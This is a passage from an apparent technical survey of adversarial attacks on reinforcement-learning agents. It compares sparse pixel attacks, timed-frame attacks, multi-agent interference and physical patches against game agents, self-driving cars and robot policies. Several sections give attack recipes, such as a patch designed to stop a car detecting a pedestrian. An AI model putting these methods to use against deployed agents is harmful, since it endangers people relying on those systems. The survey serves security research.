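On 2s3z, two waves, or eight steps of interference, reduced an ordinary QMIX team's win rate from 98.0% to 39.8%. Random interference for the same number of steps reduced it only to 80.4%. On 8m, a single wave of four steps reduced the win rate from 97.6% to 11.4%. The timing and choice of victims therefore matter a great deal when the attacker can act only briefly. They mattered less in Lin and colleagues' test, where random actions throughout the battle were almost enough to make the team lose.

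These figures measure the effect of controlling the agents' actions directly. An attacker who can only change observations would first have to mislead the agents into taking each chosen action, often several agents at once, so the same plan would probably do less damage with d-JSMA.

### Hiding teammates from one another

The attack in Lee and colleagues' 2026 study is closer to JSMA because it ranks individual features. It randomly divides the team into two groups, then estimates how much each feature observed by one group helps predict the other group's actions, a measure called mutual information. The attacker sets the highest-ranked features to zero, which mostly hides the other group from view. The attacker can also replace some agents' actions with ones that reveal little about what the rest of the team is doing.

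On the 2s3z map, the attack can hide 32 of the 80 features from one agent, the same number that describe its four teammates. An ordinary QMIX team won only 3.1% of its battles under this attack. But on this map the attacker can also replace that agent's action at every step. The hidden features may have contributed little to the losses, since Lin and colleagues' team won only 3.4% of the time when one member acted randomly throughout.

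*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Misalign, an attack that also exploits the connections between agents but changes only their observations. The attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then makes small changes to the observations that disrupt the usual agreement between them. The attacker needs neither the agents' weights nor a record of their actions, and observations from as few as 1,000 steps can be enough. This is much less knowledge than d-JSMA requires, but the attacker must still be able to alter the observations.

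He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, returned to an attack on a single Stalker on 2s3z. A network trained on earlier attacks generates each change, taking the preceding changes into account. Their attack reduced the team's reward more than an earlier attack designed for teams did. It limits the L2 distance but can alter every feature, so the result is little evidence of how few features an attacker needs.

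In other tasks too, the number of misled agents can matter more than the size of the changes. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested teams of agents that jointly control a simulated running robot and must avoid unsafe behaviour. Larger changes to the observations usually had little effect on the amount of unsafe behaviour, but misleading three agents instead of one had a clearer effect. A small L0 distance for each agent is therefore a poor measure of the danger to a team without the number of misled agents.

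## How few pixels and frames are enough against game-playing agents

An attack on a single agent can be limited to a few pixels in each frame or a few frames in each episode. Qu, Sun and colleagues tried both on Atari games in *Minimalistic Attacks* (2021, first posted in 2019). Changing one pixel per attacked frame cut Breakout scores by more than half for agents trained with four different algorithms. Altering six frames in an episode removed almost all of one agent's score. The researchers found the pixels with a genetic search instead of a Jacobian, so the results don't show that JSMA would find them.

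### Searching for pixels without derivatives

The attacked agents were trained with DQN and three other algorithms on six games. The attacker didn't have the network's weights but could search for an effective change by submitting altered observations and seeing how probable each action became. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already used a similar search against image classifiers.

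Each candidate lists a position and one new value for every pixel the attacker may change. The program combines the better candidates into new ones, as in Kotyan and Vargas's evolutionary search. Qu and colleagues allowed at most 400 queries to the network per frame.

The search tries to maximise a margin. If a₀ is the action the agent would have chosen and δ is the change to the observation s, then:

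margin = (highest probability of any other action at s + δ) − (probability of a₀ at s + δ)

If the original probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the margin is −0.5. A candidate that changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 raises the margin to −0.2, so the search is likely to keep it. A candidate that changes them to 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05 raises the margin to 0.05, making the second action the most probable.

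JSMA's score uses derivatives to estimate the effect of a change, whereas this margin measures the effect directly. The margin also depends only on the original action and the most probable alternative, so actions with negligible probability can't distort it.

Under the margin, a switch to any other action counts equally as a success, even if it does no harm. Kos and Song point out in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that Pong's six actions have only three effects: moving up, moving down and doing nothing. A pixel change that switches the agent from one "up" action to the other counts as a success but leaves the paddle's movement unchanged. Aiming for a harmful action might do more damage with each successful change, though a particular action is harder to reach.

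The small number of queries suggests that effective pixels are not extremely rare. An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 positions, so 400 queries would cover less than 6% of them even if each tested a new one. The search may do better than random guessing, but it must first come across a useful region of the frame.

### Choosing frames by entropy

To decide which frames to attack, Qu and colleagues used the entropy of the agent's action probabilities:

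H = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a), summed over all actions a

Here π(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is low when the agent strongly prefers one action and high when it has no clear preference. With three actions, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08. The attacker alters a frame only if the entropy is below a threshold, assuming that a strong preference means the choice matters.

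The action is also hardest to change in these frames. The margin starts at −0.85 in the first example and at −0.05 in the second. The attacker therefore accepts a harder search in return for a more harmful mistake.

In the tests of how many pixels an attack needs, the attacker altered only frames with below-average entropy, so the one-pixel result for Breakout comes from an attack that left many frames unaltered.

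The most extreme result with few pixels came from Qbert, a game where the player scores by hopping on cubes to change their colour. Changing two pixels reduced a DQN agent's score from 10,000 to 0.

The most extreme result with few frames came from a DQN agent playing Breakout, whose score fell 94%, from 224 to 13.7, when the attacker altered six of about 535 frames (1.1%). Breakout normally gives the player five lives, so this is just over one altered frame per life. Missing the ball once loses a life, which makes the game especially suitable for a well-timed attack.

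### One pixel or four?

The agents see a stack of four frames, so "one pixel" could mean one feature in one frame or the same position in all four. The study doesn't specify which. Each of its candidates has a position and a value but no frame.

The Breakout attack probably changed the same position in all four frames. *Minimalistic Attacks* describes it as changing 0.01% of the input, which is closer to one of the 7,056 positions in a frame (0.014%) than to one of the 28,224 features across all four frames (0.0035%). However, the researchers may have calculated the percentage from a single frame. If the attack did change all four, the L0 distance is 4 by the measure used for JSMA, which counts every feature separately.

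The difference also affects what the attacker must control. Three of the four frames arrived at earlier steps, so changing all four at once requires access to the agent's stored input. An attacker who can alter only new frames changes one feature at a time, but that feature stays in the stack for the current decision and the next three, so six altered frames could influence up to 24 decisions.

### When the agent cares about its choice

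Researchers had begun limiting the number of attacked frames two years earlier. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the strategically timed attack. It uses the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = max π(a) − min π(a)

The attacker alters the observation only when c(s) reaches a chosen threshold. For a DQN agent, a softmax turns the action values into probabilities before c(s) is computed. In one Pong example, c(s) was small while the ball was far from the paddle, and an attack at that point had no effect on the score. An attack at step 84, when the agent strongly preferred to move up, made it move down and miss the ball.

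The attack used the Carlini-Wagner method on selected frames to make the agent choose its least preferred action. In five Atari games, altering only 25% of the steps on average reduced the return as much as attacking every step. The attack could change every pixel in a selected frame by a small amount, up to about 0.007, so it limited the number of frames but not the number of pixels.

The preference gap and the entropy often agree. For the two sets of probabilities above, the gaps are 0.85 and 0.15, so both rules favour attacking the first frame. Both can underestimate a frame's importance when different actions have the same effect. If a Pong agent gives a probability of 0.5 to each of its two "up" actions, it is certain to move up, but the gap is only 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 instead of zero.

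Lin, Hong and colleagues also tried to steer agents into a particular state, using a method they called the enchanting attack. A model predicts future frames, and a planner samples 2,000 action sequences and repeatedly refines the best 400. The attacker alters the observation to make the agent take the first action of the best plan, then plans again from the new state. For targets fewer than 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies made the future harder to predict.

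### When the agent expects a reward

Kos and Song attacked a Pong agent trained with A3C, which learns an estimate of future reward alongside its policy. They applied FGSM with an ε of 0.001 only when the agent's estimate for the unaltered frame exceeded 1.4.

This attack altered about 120 frames per episode and was very effective. Altering every tenth frame regardless of the estimate affected about as many frames, 125 per episode, but did little damage. Timing therefore mattered far more than the number of altered frames.

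A high expected reward doesn't always mean that the next action matters, because the agent may be about to win the point whatever it does. The preference gap avoids this problem because it compares actions within the same state.

Kos and Song also found that computing a new FGSM change only every tenth frame, and reusing it on the frames in between, worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. This saves computation, but the attack still alters every frame.

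Similar savings are possible for attacks on a few pixels. A genetic search with 400 queries per frame is slow against an agent that acts many times a second. *Frame-Correlation Transfers Trigger Economical Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) speeds up such a search by reusing information from earlier frames. This often reduced the computing time to nearly zero in tests on four policies and six Atari games.

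### Predicting the damage

An agent's strong preference for an action doesn't always mark the most dangerous moment to attack. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The strategically timed attack tended to strike on straight roads, where the agent had a strong preference because it could gain more reward, but misleading the car near a corner was more dangerous.

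Their critical point attack predicts what a wrong action will lead to. In TORCS, it works as follows:

1. Predict where the car will be in three steps without an attack.
2. For each of 200 steering angles, predict where the car will be if the agent uses that angle for one step and then drives normally.
3. Compare the distances from the centre of the road. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold, make the agent choose that angle. Otherwise, wait for the next step.

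In one test, the predictions of which attacks would cause a crash were 81.5% accurate. The attacker has to choose a measure of damage, such as the distance from the centre of the road or between the ball and the paddle. The researchers therefore also trained an antagonist, a second agent that receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. At each step, it decides whether to attack and which action to make the victim take, up to a fixed number of attacks.

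| Attacked steps needed | Pong | Breakout | TORCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategically timed attack | 6 | 5 | about 80 |
| Antagonist | 3 | 3 | not reported |
| Critical point attack | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The antagonist also needed between one and five steps to sharply reduce the return in four simulated robot tasks.

The Pong and Breakout figures seem to count attacks per ball, not per game. Sun and colleagues report that the strategically timed attack used six steps in Pong, or 9.0% of the total, which implies an episode of about 67 steps. A full game is much longer, and losing all 21 points at two attacked steps per point would take at least 42 attacked steps. These results are therefore not directly comparable with the 120 frames per episode in Kos and Song's test, or with the six frames in Breakout.

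The critical point attack also uses a Carlini-Wagner attack on the chosen frames, with no limit on how many pixels change. It can succeed in so few steps only if it can force almost any action the attacker wants, which may be impossible by changing just one or two pixels.

Waiting for the right moment to attack does not always help. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trained an attacker to decide when to jam a controller's signals. To crash 95% of episodes, it needed 34 steps of jamming for a pendulum and 35 for a pole on a cart, compared with 30 for an attacker that jammed from the start. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the trained attacker needed 31 steps, while the one that jammed from the start needed more than 80. Blocking a signal is different from changing a few pixels, but the results suggest that timing helps much more in some tasks than in others.

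Continuous control also needs different timing rules, because there is no list of actions to calculate a preference gap from. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes the Tentative Frame Attack for these tasks.

### Learning to draw the changes

Yu and Sun, in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained a network to produce the altered frames. Their attack, advRL-GAN, has four steps:

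1. Compress the current frame into a short internal description.
2. Add a learned change to that description.
3. Turn the result back into a frame with a second network, the generator.
4. Show this frame to the victim and use the victim's reward, with the sign reversed, to train the attack.

A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish altered frames from real ones, which pushes the generator to produce realistic frames. Training also penalises the L1 distance and encourages changes that make the victim choose its worst action. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights but must know which action the victim rates lowest and train against the victim for 800,000 steps.

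The table compares advRL-GAN with the best of several attacks that the researchers made on a substitute network and transferred to the victim. Its last column converts the average change into the number of features that would produce the same total if each went from black to white, assuming the standard stack of 28,224 features:

| Game | Return without attack | Best transferred attack | advRL-GAN | Equivalent black-to-white changes |
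|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.83 | 44.40 | 38.23 | 2.7 |
| Pong | 20.62 | 19.50 | −12.07 | 4.4 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,890 | 1,766.7 | 51 |

The advantage is large only in Pong, where the other attacks hardly transferred at all. An attacker with the victim's weights could still do more damage in all three games. (The published results contain at least one error: they list an average of −22 for a white-box attack on Pong, although the lowest possible score is −21.)

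Yu and Sun describe the changes as sparse because pictures of them show most of the difference around important objects, such as the ball and paddle, but they give no pixel counts. In Pong, the total change is equivalent to turning about four features from black to white, which could also be thousands of tiny changes. A generator that redraws the whole frame is unlikely to reproduce the remaining pixels exactly. The results show that a very small total change can be enough, but not that the L0 distance is small.

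The attack also depends on a combination of training goals. In Pong, removing any one of three of them (the worst-action goal, the L1 penalty or a constraint on the internal description) raised the victim's return by about 32 to 33 points, so the victim played almost as well as it did without an attack. Removing the L1 penalty also made the changes larger.

### Patches against robots and cars

Studies from 2025 and 2026 of attacks on robots and self-driving cars mostly limit where the attacker can change the image, not how many pixels can change. The attacker designs a patch, such as a printed image, and places it in view of the agent's camera. The patch can cover thousands of pixels but leaves most of the scene unchanged.

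In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), a simulated car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk while a patch on a bus shelter is designed to stop the car's model from detecting the pedestrian. When the car is ten metres from the crosswalk, the patch covers 5 to 7% of the width of the camera image. If both the patch and the image were square, the patch would cover about 0.25 to 0.5% of the image, equivalent to 18 to 35 pixels of an Atari frame. But the patch becomes visible at about 30 metres, so at 30 km/h it would be in view for more than two seconds before the car reached the ten-metre mark.

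A patch therefore usually affects a long run of frames, unlike a timed attack, which affects a few. *Beyond Crash* (2026) uses this persistence to lead a self-driving car to a destination the attacker chooses. A vehicle in front displays a patch and changes it based on how the victim responds. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tests patches for two simpler goals, stopping and steering. To make the car stop, it optimises the patch to shrink the distances to the points where the car plans to go next. *Off the Rails* (2026) trains patches of 256 by 256 pixels across many scenes and places them on other vehicles.

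Patches can also be highly effective against vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a patch on the robot's arm made the robot fail every task. A patch on an object caused failure rates of up to 94.6% on a set of long tasks.

The same study tested random noise, which requires no search for vulnerable pixels. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, caused an average failure rate of 84.87%. Speckle noise, which affects the whole image, caused 83.3%, and Gaussian noise, which shifts all the pixels by random amounts, caused 48.46%. These rates don't establish that a few large changes are more harmful than many small ones, because speckle noise was almost as harmful as salt-and-pepper noise and the rates also depend on how strong each kind of noise was.

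Some attacks limit both the area they change and the size of the changes. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the model's attention, its internal weighting of different parts of the image, to choose which parts to change. No pixel may change by more than 4 brightness levels out of 255, and the attacker can also limit the share of the image that changes. The attack requires access to the part of the model that processes images.

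Other studies reduce what the attacker needs to know:

- Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, design a fixed patch from only the beginning of a robot's movement, then leave it in all later frames. It significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots.
- *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) trains one patch of limited area to work at random positions and to transfer to other robot policies.
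- *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) steers the robot towards a chosen action with a natural-looking patch. In its black-box version, the attacker sees only the actions the robot's policy produces.
- *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) uses only the general vision-language model from which developers built the robot policy.

Choosing a few features can also help an attacker when the input is a list of measurements. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two ways of distributing the same total change across a robot's observations. Spreading it evenly caused only minor deviations from the robot's path, while concentrating it on measurements from in front of the robot was more effective. This is similar to JSMA, except that the attacker chose measurements by their direction from the robot instead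 of ranking features by their derivatives.

Researchers have also tried limiting how often they attack a robot's observations. *ANNIE* (2025) compares an adaptive schedule with attacks on every frame, every second frame and every third frame. For each task, the researchers also train a separate model on about 240 demonstrations to learn patterns of behaviour and the associated safety risks.

### What this means for JSMA

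The one-pixel and two-pixel results show that some agents are vulnerable to extremely sparse changes. JSMA might miss those changes because the derivative at a pixel's current value can poorly predict the effect of turning the pixel black or white. The original version of JSMA can't attempt a one-pixel attack, since it changes pixels in pairs.

The closest evidence for using derivatives to choose pixels is the L1 attack by Huang and colleagues, which shows that derivatives can identify useful pixels to change in a game frame. But that attack wasn't limited to one or two pixels and was meant to cause any wrong action, so it doesn't show that derivatives would find the best single pixel or make the agent take a chosen action.

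Attacks guided by derivatives can also miss sparse changes that would fool the model. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that Sparse-PGD missed such changes on image classifiers trained against sparse attacks. The problem may be much smaller for agents without such training.

Researchers could compare JSMA's choice of a single pixel with the best possible choice. Setting each position in an 84 by 84 frame to black and then to white, in all four stacked frames at once, takes 14,112 runs of the network. This would show which of these changes alter the agent's action, and whether JSMA's highest-scoring pixel is among them. Testing every pair of positions this way would take almost 100 million runs per observation, so an attacker who wants to change two pixels needs a way to narrow the search.

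The timing rules don't depend on how the attacker alters a frame, so an attacker could combine them with JSMA. Lin, Hong and colleagues list JSMA as one way to produce their adversarial examples, but they chose the Carlini-Wagner attack because it overcomes several defences. Attacking only a quarter of the frames would cut JSMA's computation by about three quarters, but each attacked frame would still need a full search before the agent acts.

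## What limits sparse attacks on agents

An attacker can take as long as needed to run JSMA on a saved observation, but has only a fraction of a second per frame while an agent is playing and often can't access the agent's stored input. Even a change that alters the agent's action may not reduce its reward.

### Time between frames

The Pong agent that Behzadan and Munir attacked received eight frames per second, or one every 125 milliseconds. One iteration of the full pair search scores 328 million pairs, so an attacker would have to score about 2.6 billion pairs per second to finish one iteration between frames. Behzadan and Munir noted that the attacker must either work faster than the victim samples the game, delay the frames, or predict them in advance.

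In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021) class JSMA among the methods that are too slow to use in real time, though they did not time it. They calculated the time available to an attacker as the interval between frames minus the time the agent needs to respond. Atari games normally run at 60 frames per second, which left 16.3 milliseconds for an attack on a DQN agent playing Pong. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds, well within that limit.

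Their judgement is surely right for the full pair search, but JSMA on probabilities can replace that search with one backward pass and a sort. If each step takes about as long as FGSM, 12 steps fit into 16.3 milliseconds, enough to change 24 features. At eight frames per second, about 96 steps would fit. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, changing one or two pixels was sometimes enough, so a fast version of JSMA might work in real time against some agents. This is only an estimate, since none of these studies measured how long JSMA takes against an agent.

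Robot policies are larger networks, which makes each step slower. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), the attention-guided attack on vision-language-action models described earlier, alters a camera image so that the model's vision encoder produces features pointing in a different direction from those of the original image. Each step takes about 0.06 seconds on a fast graphics processor. When the attack changed only selected parts of the image, the robot failed 91% of its simulated tasks on average with four steps per frame and all of them with six. Six steps take about 0.36 seconds, so the attack can process fewer than three frames per second.

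### Reusing and precomputing changes

An attacker can save time by using the same change on several frames, as Kos and Song did with FGSM in Pong. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that computes a change from a few frames and applies it to later ones, and lists it as real-time. But when Tekgul and colleagues ran a version of it against the DQN Pong agent, computing the change took 5.3 seconds, so the attacker would have to pause the game or start the attack late.

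The computation can also happen before the game. Tekgul and colleagues prepared a universal perturbation, a fixed change that works on almost any input:

1. Record one episode and copy the agent's network.
2. Keep the inputs for which the agent's preferences among its actions differ most.
3. Go through these inputs one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the agent's action, add the smallest extra change that succeeds, then limit the total change to each pixel to ε.
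4. Repeat until the perturbation changes the action for at least 95% of the inputs, or until a set number of rounds has passed.

Preparing the attack on the DQN Pong agent took 36 seconds when each of the four stacked frames had its own perturbation and 138 seconds when all four shared one. Adding the prepared perturbation during play took only 0.027 milliseconds. With an ε of 0.01, the agent's score fell from 21, the maximum, to −21 with separate perturbations and −19.8 with a shared one.

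A single universal perturbation doesn't let the attacker choose which action the agent takes. In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) therefore prepare one perturbation, or mask, for each action. They adjust each mask to make its action as probable as possible on average over 10,000 recorded observations. During the game, a separate policy picks the target action, and the attacker adds the matching mask to the newest frame.

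These precomputed changes can affect every pixel, so they solve the time problem by giving up sparsity. It is unclear whether a sparse universal perturbation would work in a game. The ball in Pong moves, so a pixel that matters in one frame may be irrelevant in the next. However, Sheatsley and colleagues could reuse changes to three features across many network traffic records.

Some evidence also comes from Space Invaders, a game of shooting descending aliens. In *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin averaged the derivatives over one episode and added the resulting mask to every frame of later episodes. Masks that put larger changes on more influential pixels worked, while masks of the same L2 size that changed every pixel equally did not. Against Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, a mask with an L2 size of about 84 brightness levels,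 compared with 255 for turning one pixel from black to white, was enough to reduce the agent's score to that of random play.

The result suggests that concentrating a fixed amount of change in fewer pixels helps, but the mask may still have altered thousands of pixels. In other games, Tekgul and colleagues also succeeded with perturbations that had the same limit for every pixel, so the advantage may not be general.

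### The screen and the stored input

An attacker needs write access to the agent's memory to alter all four stacked frames, and Hussenot and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker would rarely have such access. Tekgul and colleagues point out that an attacker who did have it wouldn't need adversarial examples, because overwriting the memory would ruin the agent's play.

An attacker who cannot change the stored frames can instead alter only the newest one, computing derivatives for that frame alone and keeping the older, already altered frames in the stack. Hussenot and colleagues tested this in Space Invaders with FGSM and stronger versions of it. An average change of no more than 0.1 brightness levels per pixel still cut the scores of DQN and Rainbow agents by more than half, and 0.2 levels reduced them to the level of random play.

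An ordinary 8-bit image can't store a change of 0.2 brightness levels. JSMA has an advantage here because rounding doesn't affect a pixel that goes from black to white.

Restricting the attack to the newest frame also makes JSMA faster. One frame of 80 by 80 pixels has 6,400 features and about 20 million pairs of features, a sixteenth as many pairs as the full stack. But each change stays in the stack for the next three inputs. If the attacker changes two features per frame, the stack contains eight changed features after four frames, so counting the changes in only one frame understates the L0 distance for the agent's whole input. The older changes may also counteract the newer ones. If the attacker wanted the paddle to go up and now wants it to go down, six of the eight changes were chosen for earlier decisions.

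The attacker may also have to alter the screen before the agent's program processes it. Tekgul and colleagues' program shrinks each frame from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84, so each input pixel covers about 4.8 screen pixels. If the program averages over that area, turning one screen pixel from black to white brightens the input pixel by only about 21% of its full range. A one-pixel attack on the agent's input may therefore require changing a small block of screen pixels.

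An attacker can account for this by extending the chain rule through the resizing step, which gives the derivatives with respect to the screen pixels. *CopyCAT* likewise requires the processing between the screen and the network to be differentiable. But a colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels has 100,800 features, which form about 5.1 billion pairs. That is more than 15 times as many pairs as in the four small frames of the Pong experiment, so JSMA would need a faster way to choose features.

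Changing exact pixels in the physical world is even harder. Xiao and colleagues list ten attacks on observations and rate none as physically possible. They suggest an attacker could instead infect the software that processes camera images or intercept images sent over a wireless link.

A printed patch doesn't require such access, and an attacker can choose where to place it much as JSMA chooses features. Wang and colleagues measure how strongly the model's attention links each word of the robot's instructions to each part of the image. They keep the highest value for each part and use the resulting map to place the patch. The patch is much larger than a few pixels, which should help it survive resizing.

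### Wrong actions that cost nothing

An agent can often recover from a wrong action, whereas a classifier's wrong answer is itself a failure. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* that sending an agent down a different path often made little difference to its score. The share of actions an attack changes is therefore a poor measure of its harm.

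The share of actions that match the attacker's choice can also be misleading. In one experiment, Hussenot and colleagues tried to make a DQN agent play like a stronger Rainbow agent. The attacked agent achieved its best scores only when more than 95% of its actions matched Rainbow's. If each attempt succeeds independently 95% of the time, ten in a row succeed about 60% of the time, compared with about 3% if each succeeds 70% of the time. A 70% success rate may be enough to make a Pong agent lose, but probably not to make it follow a precise plan.

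An attack that changes every action can protect the agent from the worst outcome. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent on a grid. One square gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1, and the agent must move right at the same point to reach either. An attack that always prevents the agent's preferred action stops it from moving right there, so it never reaches the −1 square.

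A timed attack could leave that move alone and interfere later. But if the attack is untargeted, the attacker still can't choose the replacement action, which may lead the agent away from the bad square. To be sure of the lowest return, the attacker needs to choose both when to interfere and which action to cause.

### Attackers that minimise the return

Choosing the action that the victim values least is not enough either if the attacker can interfere again later. Suppose the victim expects a return of 5 from going left and 4 from going right. An attack chosen for the current step alone makes it go right. But the left path leads past a cliff, where another attack could reduce the return to 0, while the return on the right path can't fall below 3. The attacker can therefore do more damage by letting the victim go left and attacking at the cliff.

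Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, treat this planning as a reinforcement-learning problem for the attacker. At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and shows the victim an altered state s̄, which must be close to s. The probability of the next state s′ is then:

P̄(s′ | s, s̄) = Σ π(a | s̄) · P(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a

Here π(a | s̄) is the probability that the victim takes action a when it sees s̄, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads from the true state s to s′. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's reward. Methods such as FGSM, which use the values of the unattacked policy, only approximate the solution to first order.

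If the victim always chooses the same action for a given input, the altered observation s̄ affects the future only through that action. The attacker can therefore plan over a few actions instead of every possible set of pixel changes. Qiaoben and colleagues use this in a two-stage attack, first training a deceptive policy to obtain the lowest reward, then altering the observations so that the victim imitates it.

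Behzadan and Munir's losing policy played the same role, with JSMA making the pixel changes. Such a plan may call for actions that the attacker can't cause by changing a few pixels. The StarCraft attack partly addressed this problem by penalizing actions that are hard to induce. Its results with small steps are the closest evidence of how much the choice of target matters for JSMA.

The attacker can also train a network to produce the changes directly. Xiao and colleagues train one to minimise the victim's return. He and colleagues train theirs on records of earlier attacks, with an estimate of how much each change reduced later rewards. They compared several attacks on a DQN agent playing Breakout:

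| Attack | Return, weights known | Return, attack made on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 355.8 |
| FGSM on every frame | 34.3 | 118.3 |
| Strategically timed | 57.7 | 68.3 |
| PA-AD, trained to minimise return | 46.4 | 98.5 |
| TSGE, uses a deceptive policy | 6.4 | 43.7 |
| He and colleagues | 6.6 | 28.3 |

Planning does not guarantee a stronger attack. In Breakout, PA-AD did slightly worse than FGSM when the attacker knew the weights, perhaps because the main way to lose is to miss the ball, and almost any mistake near the paddle can cause a miss. The difference between attacks may be larger in games with more ways to fail. In simulated football, FGSM and similar attacks often made the player lose the ball, while the attack by He and colleagues tended to make it pass to an opponent.

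Once trained, their network needed 2.2 milliseconds per Breakout frame, compared with 8.4 for their version of FGSM. But the attack's effectiveness depended heavily on the training data. In Qbert, it reduced a DQN agent's score from 17,891 to 237 when trained on records of very successful attacks, but only to 5,021 when trained on records of random ones.

None of the attacks in the table limits the number of changed pixels. He and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, which tends to favour sparse changes, but found that an L2 penalty worked better. Their results therefore show that planning helps an attacker, but not how much it would help one who could change only a few pixels.

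### Random noise as a control

Random changes to the pixels can make an agent play badly, so a fall in score doesn't show that an attack found the right ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this with an attacker who could only record the agent playing. The attacker knew nothing about the agent's network or training and couldn't use the game to train a substitute. From 500 recorded episodes, the researchers trained a network to predict the agent's next action or next ten actions, with an average accuracy of about 90%.

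They then used FGSM and PGD, its repeated version, on the prediction network and applied the changes to agents playing Pong, Space Invaders and a pole-balancing game. At equal L2 size, neither attack lowered the score much more than random Gaussian noise did. One likely reason is that the prediction network had learned only from normal play, so its predictions became less reliable once the attack pushed the agent into unfamiliar situations.

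Random noise is much weaker than an adversarial attack when the attacker knows the network. Tekgul and colleagues found that noise did not significantly reduce their Atari agents' scores, even at an ε at which FGSM and most of the universal perturbations destroyed the agents' performance. In the *ADVLA* tests, the robot failed 23.5% of its tasks without an attack, 25.2% with random noise and 100% with the full attack. Zhao and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to doubt attacks made with little knowledge, but it does not show that adversarial examples in general are no better than noise.

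For JSMA, the matching control would set the same number of randomly chosen pixels to the same extreme values. Gaussian noise is a poor substitute because it changes every pixel slightly. The random-pixel control is worth running because salt-and-pepper noise alone caused high failure rates in the robot tests in *When Alignment Fails*. A control for the actions matters too, since the StarCraft team lost under random actions.

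Hussenot and colleagues tested whether an attack could control an agent, rather than just disrupt it, by using the attack to improve the agent's play. When they used attacks with repeated steps to steer a DQN agent towards Rainbow's actions in Space Invaders, its score rose almost to Rainbow's average. Random noise is very unlikely to produce that improvement, and FGSM's single step was not precise enough to do so. The same test would show whether JSMA can steer an agent reliably, but none of the JSMA experiments described here included it.

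Zhao and colleagues argue that adversarial changes have one advantage over noise because they can trigger a wrong action after a delay. They altered a single frame and checked whether the agent's action differed up to nine steps later. In Space Invaders, the success rate for a delayed action reached 89%. But the published results don't include how often random noise has the same effect. This experiment also needs that control, because once one altered action changes the course of the game, later actions will often differ anyway.

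### Access to the network

JSMA needs derivatives, and an attacker without the agent's weights has to estimate them or use a substitute model. The direct way to estimate them, which Xiao and colleagues describe, is to raise and lower each feature slightly and compare the network's outputs. This takes two queries per feature, or 56,448 for a standard Atari input, which they consider too slow for real time. To reduce the number of queries, they start with randomly chosen pixels and then query mainly around those with large derivatives. They consider this version too slow as well, unless the attacker reuses the perturbation on later frames.

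How well a substitute network works depends on what the attacker can train it on. In Behzadan and Munir's transfer test, the second network had learned from the same replay memory as the first. Huang and colleagues assumed less access. Their attacker had the training environment but not the agent's weights or, in some tests, its learning algorithm. Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker only recordings of play, and the attack's advantage over noise mostly disappeared.

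In a recent comparison by He and colleagues, attacks were weaker without access to the agent's weights. FGSM removed 90% of the Breakout agent's return with the weights and 67% with a substitute model. Their own attack, which plans for the whole episode, removed 98% and 92%, so this kind of planning can make up for much of the lost access.

Behzadan and Munir reported transfer rates above 70% for both JSMA and FGSM on agents, but they did not make the sizes of the two attacks' changes comparable. Sparse attacks may lose more effectiveness in transfer than these figures suggest, although the evidence from image classifiers is mixed. A fair test on agents would use the same substitute model for both attacks and report how many pixels each one changed.

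Attackers can target some robot policies without having all of their weights. The attack in *ADVLA* needs the weights of the vision encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model, but not those of the language model or the part that produces the actions. *ADVLA* tests the attack on OpenVLA, whose weights are public. The attack can succeed by changing fewer than 10% of the image's patches, but each patch contains many pixels, so this is not evidence that JSMA would work on such a robot.

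## Defences for classifiers and agents

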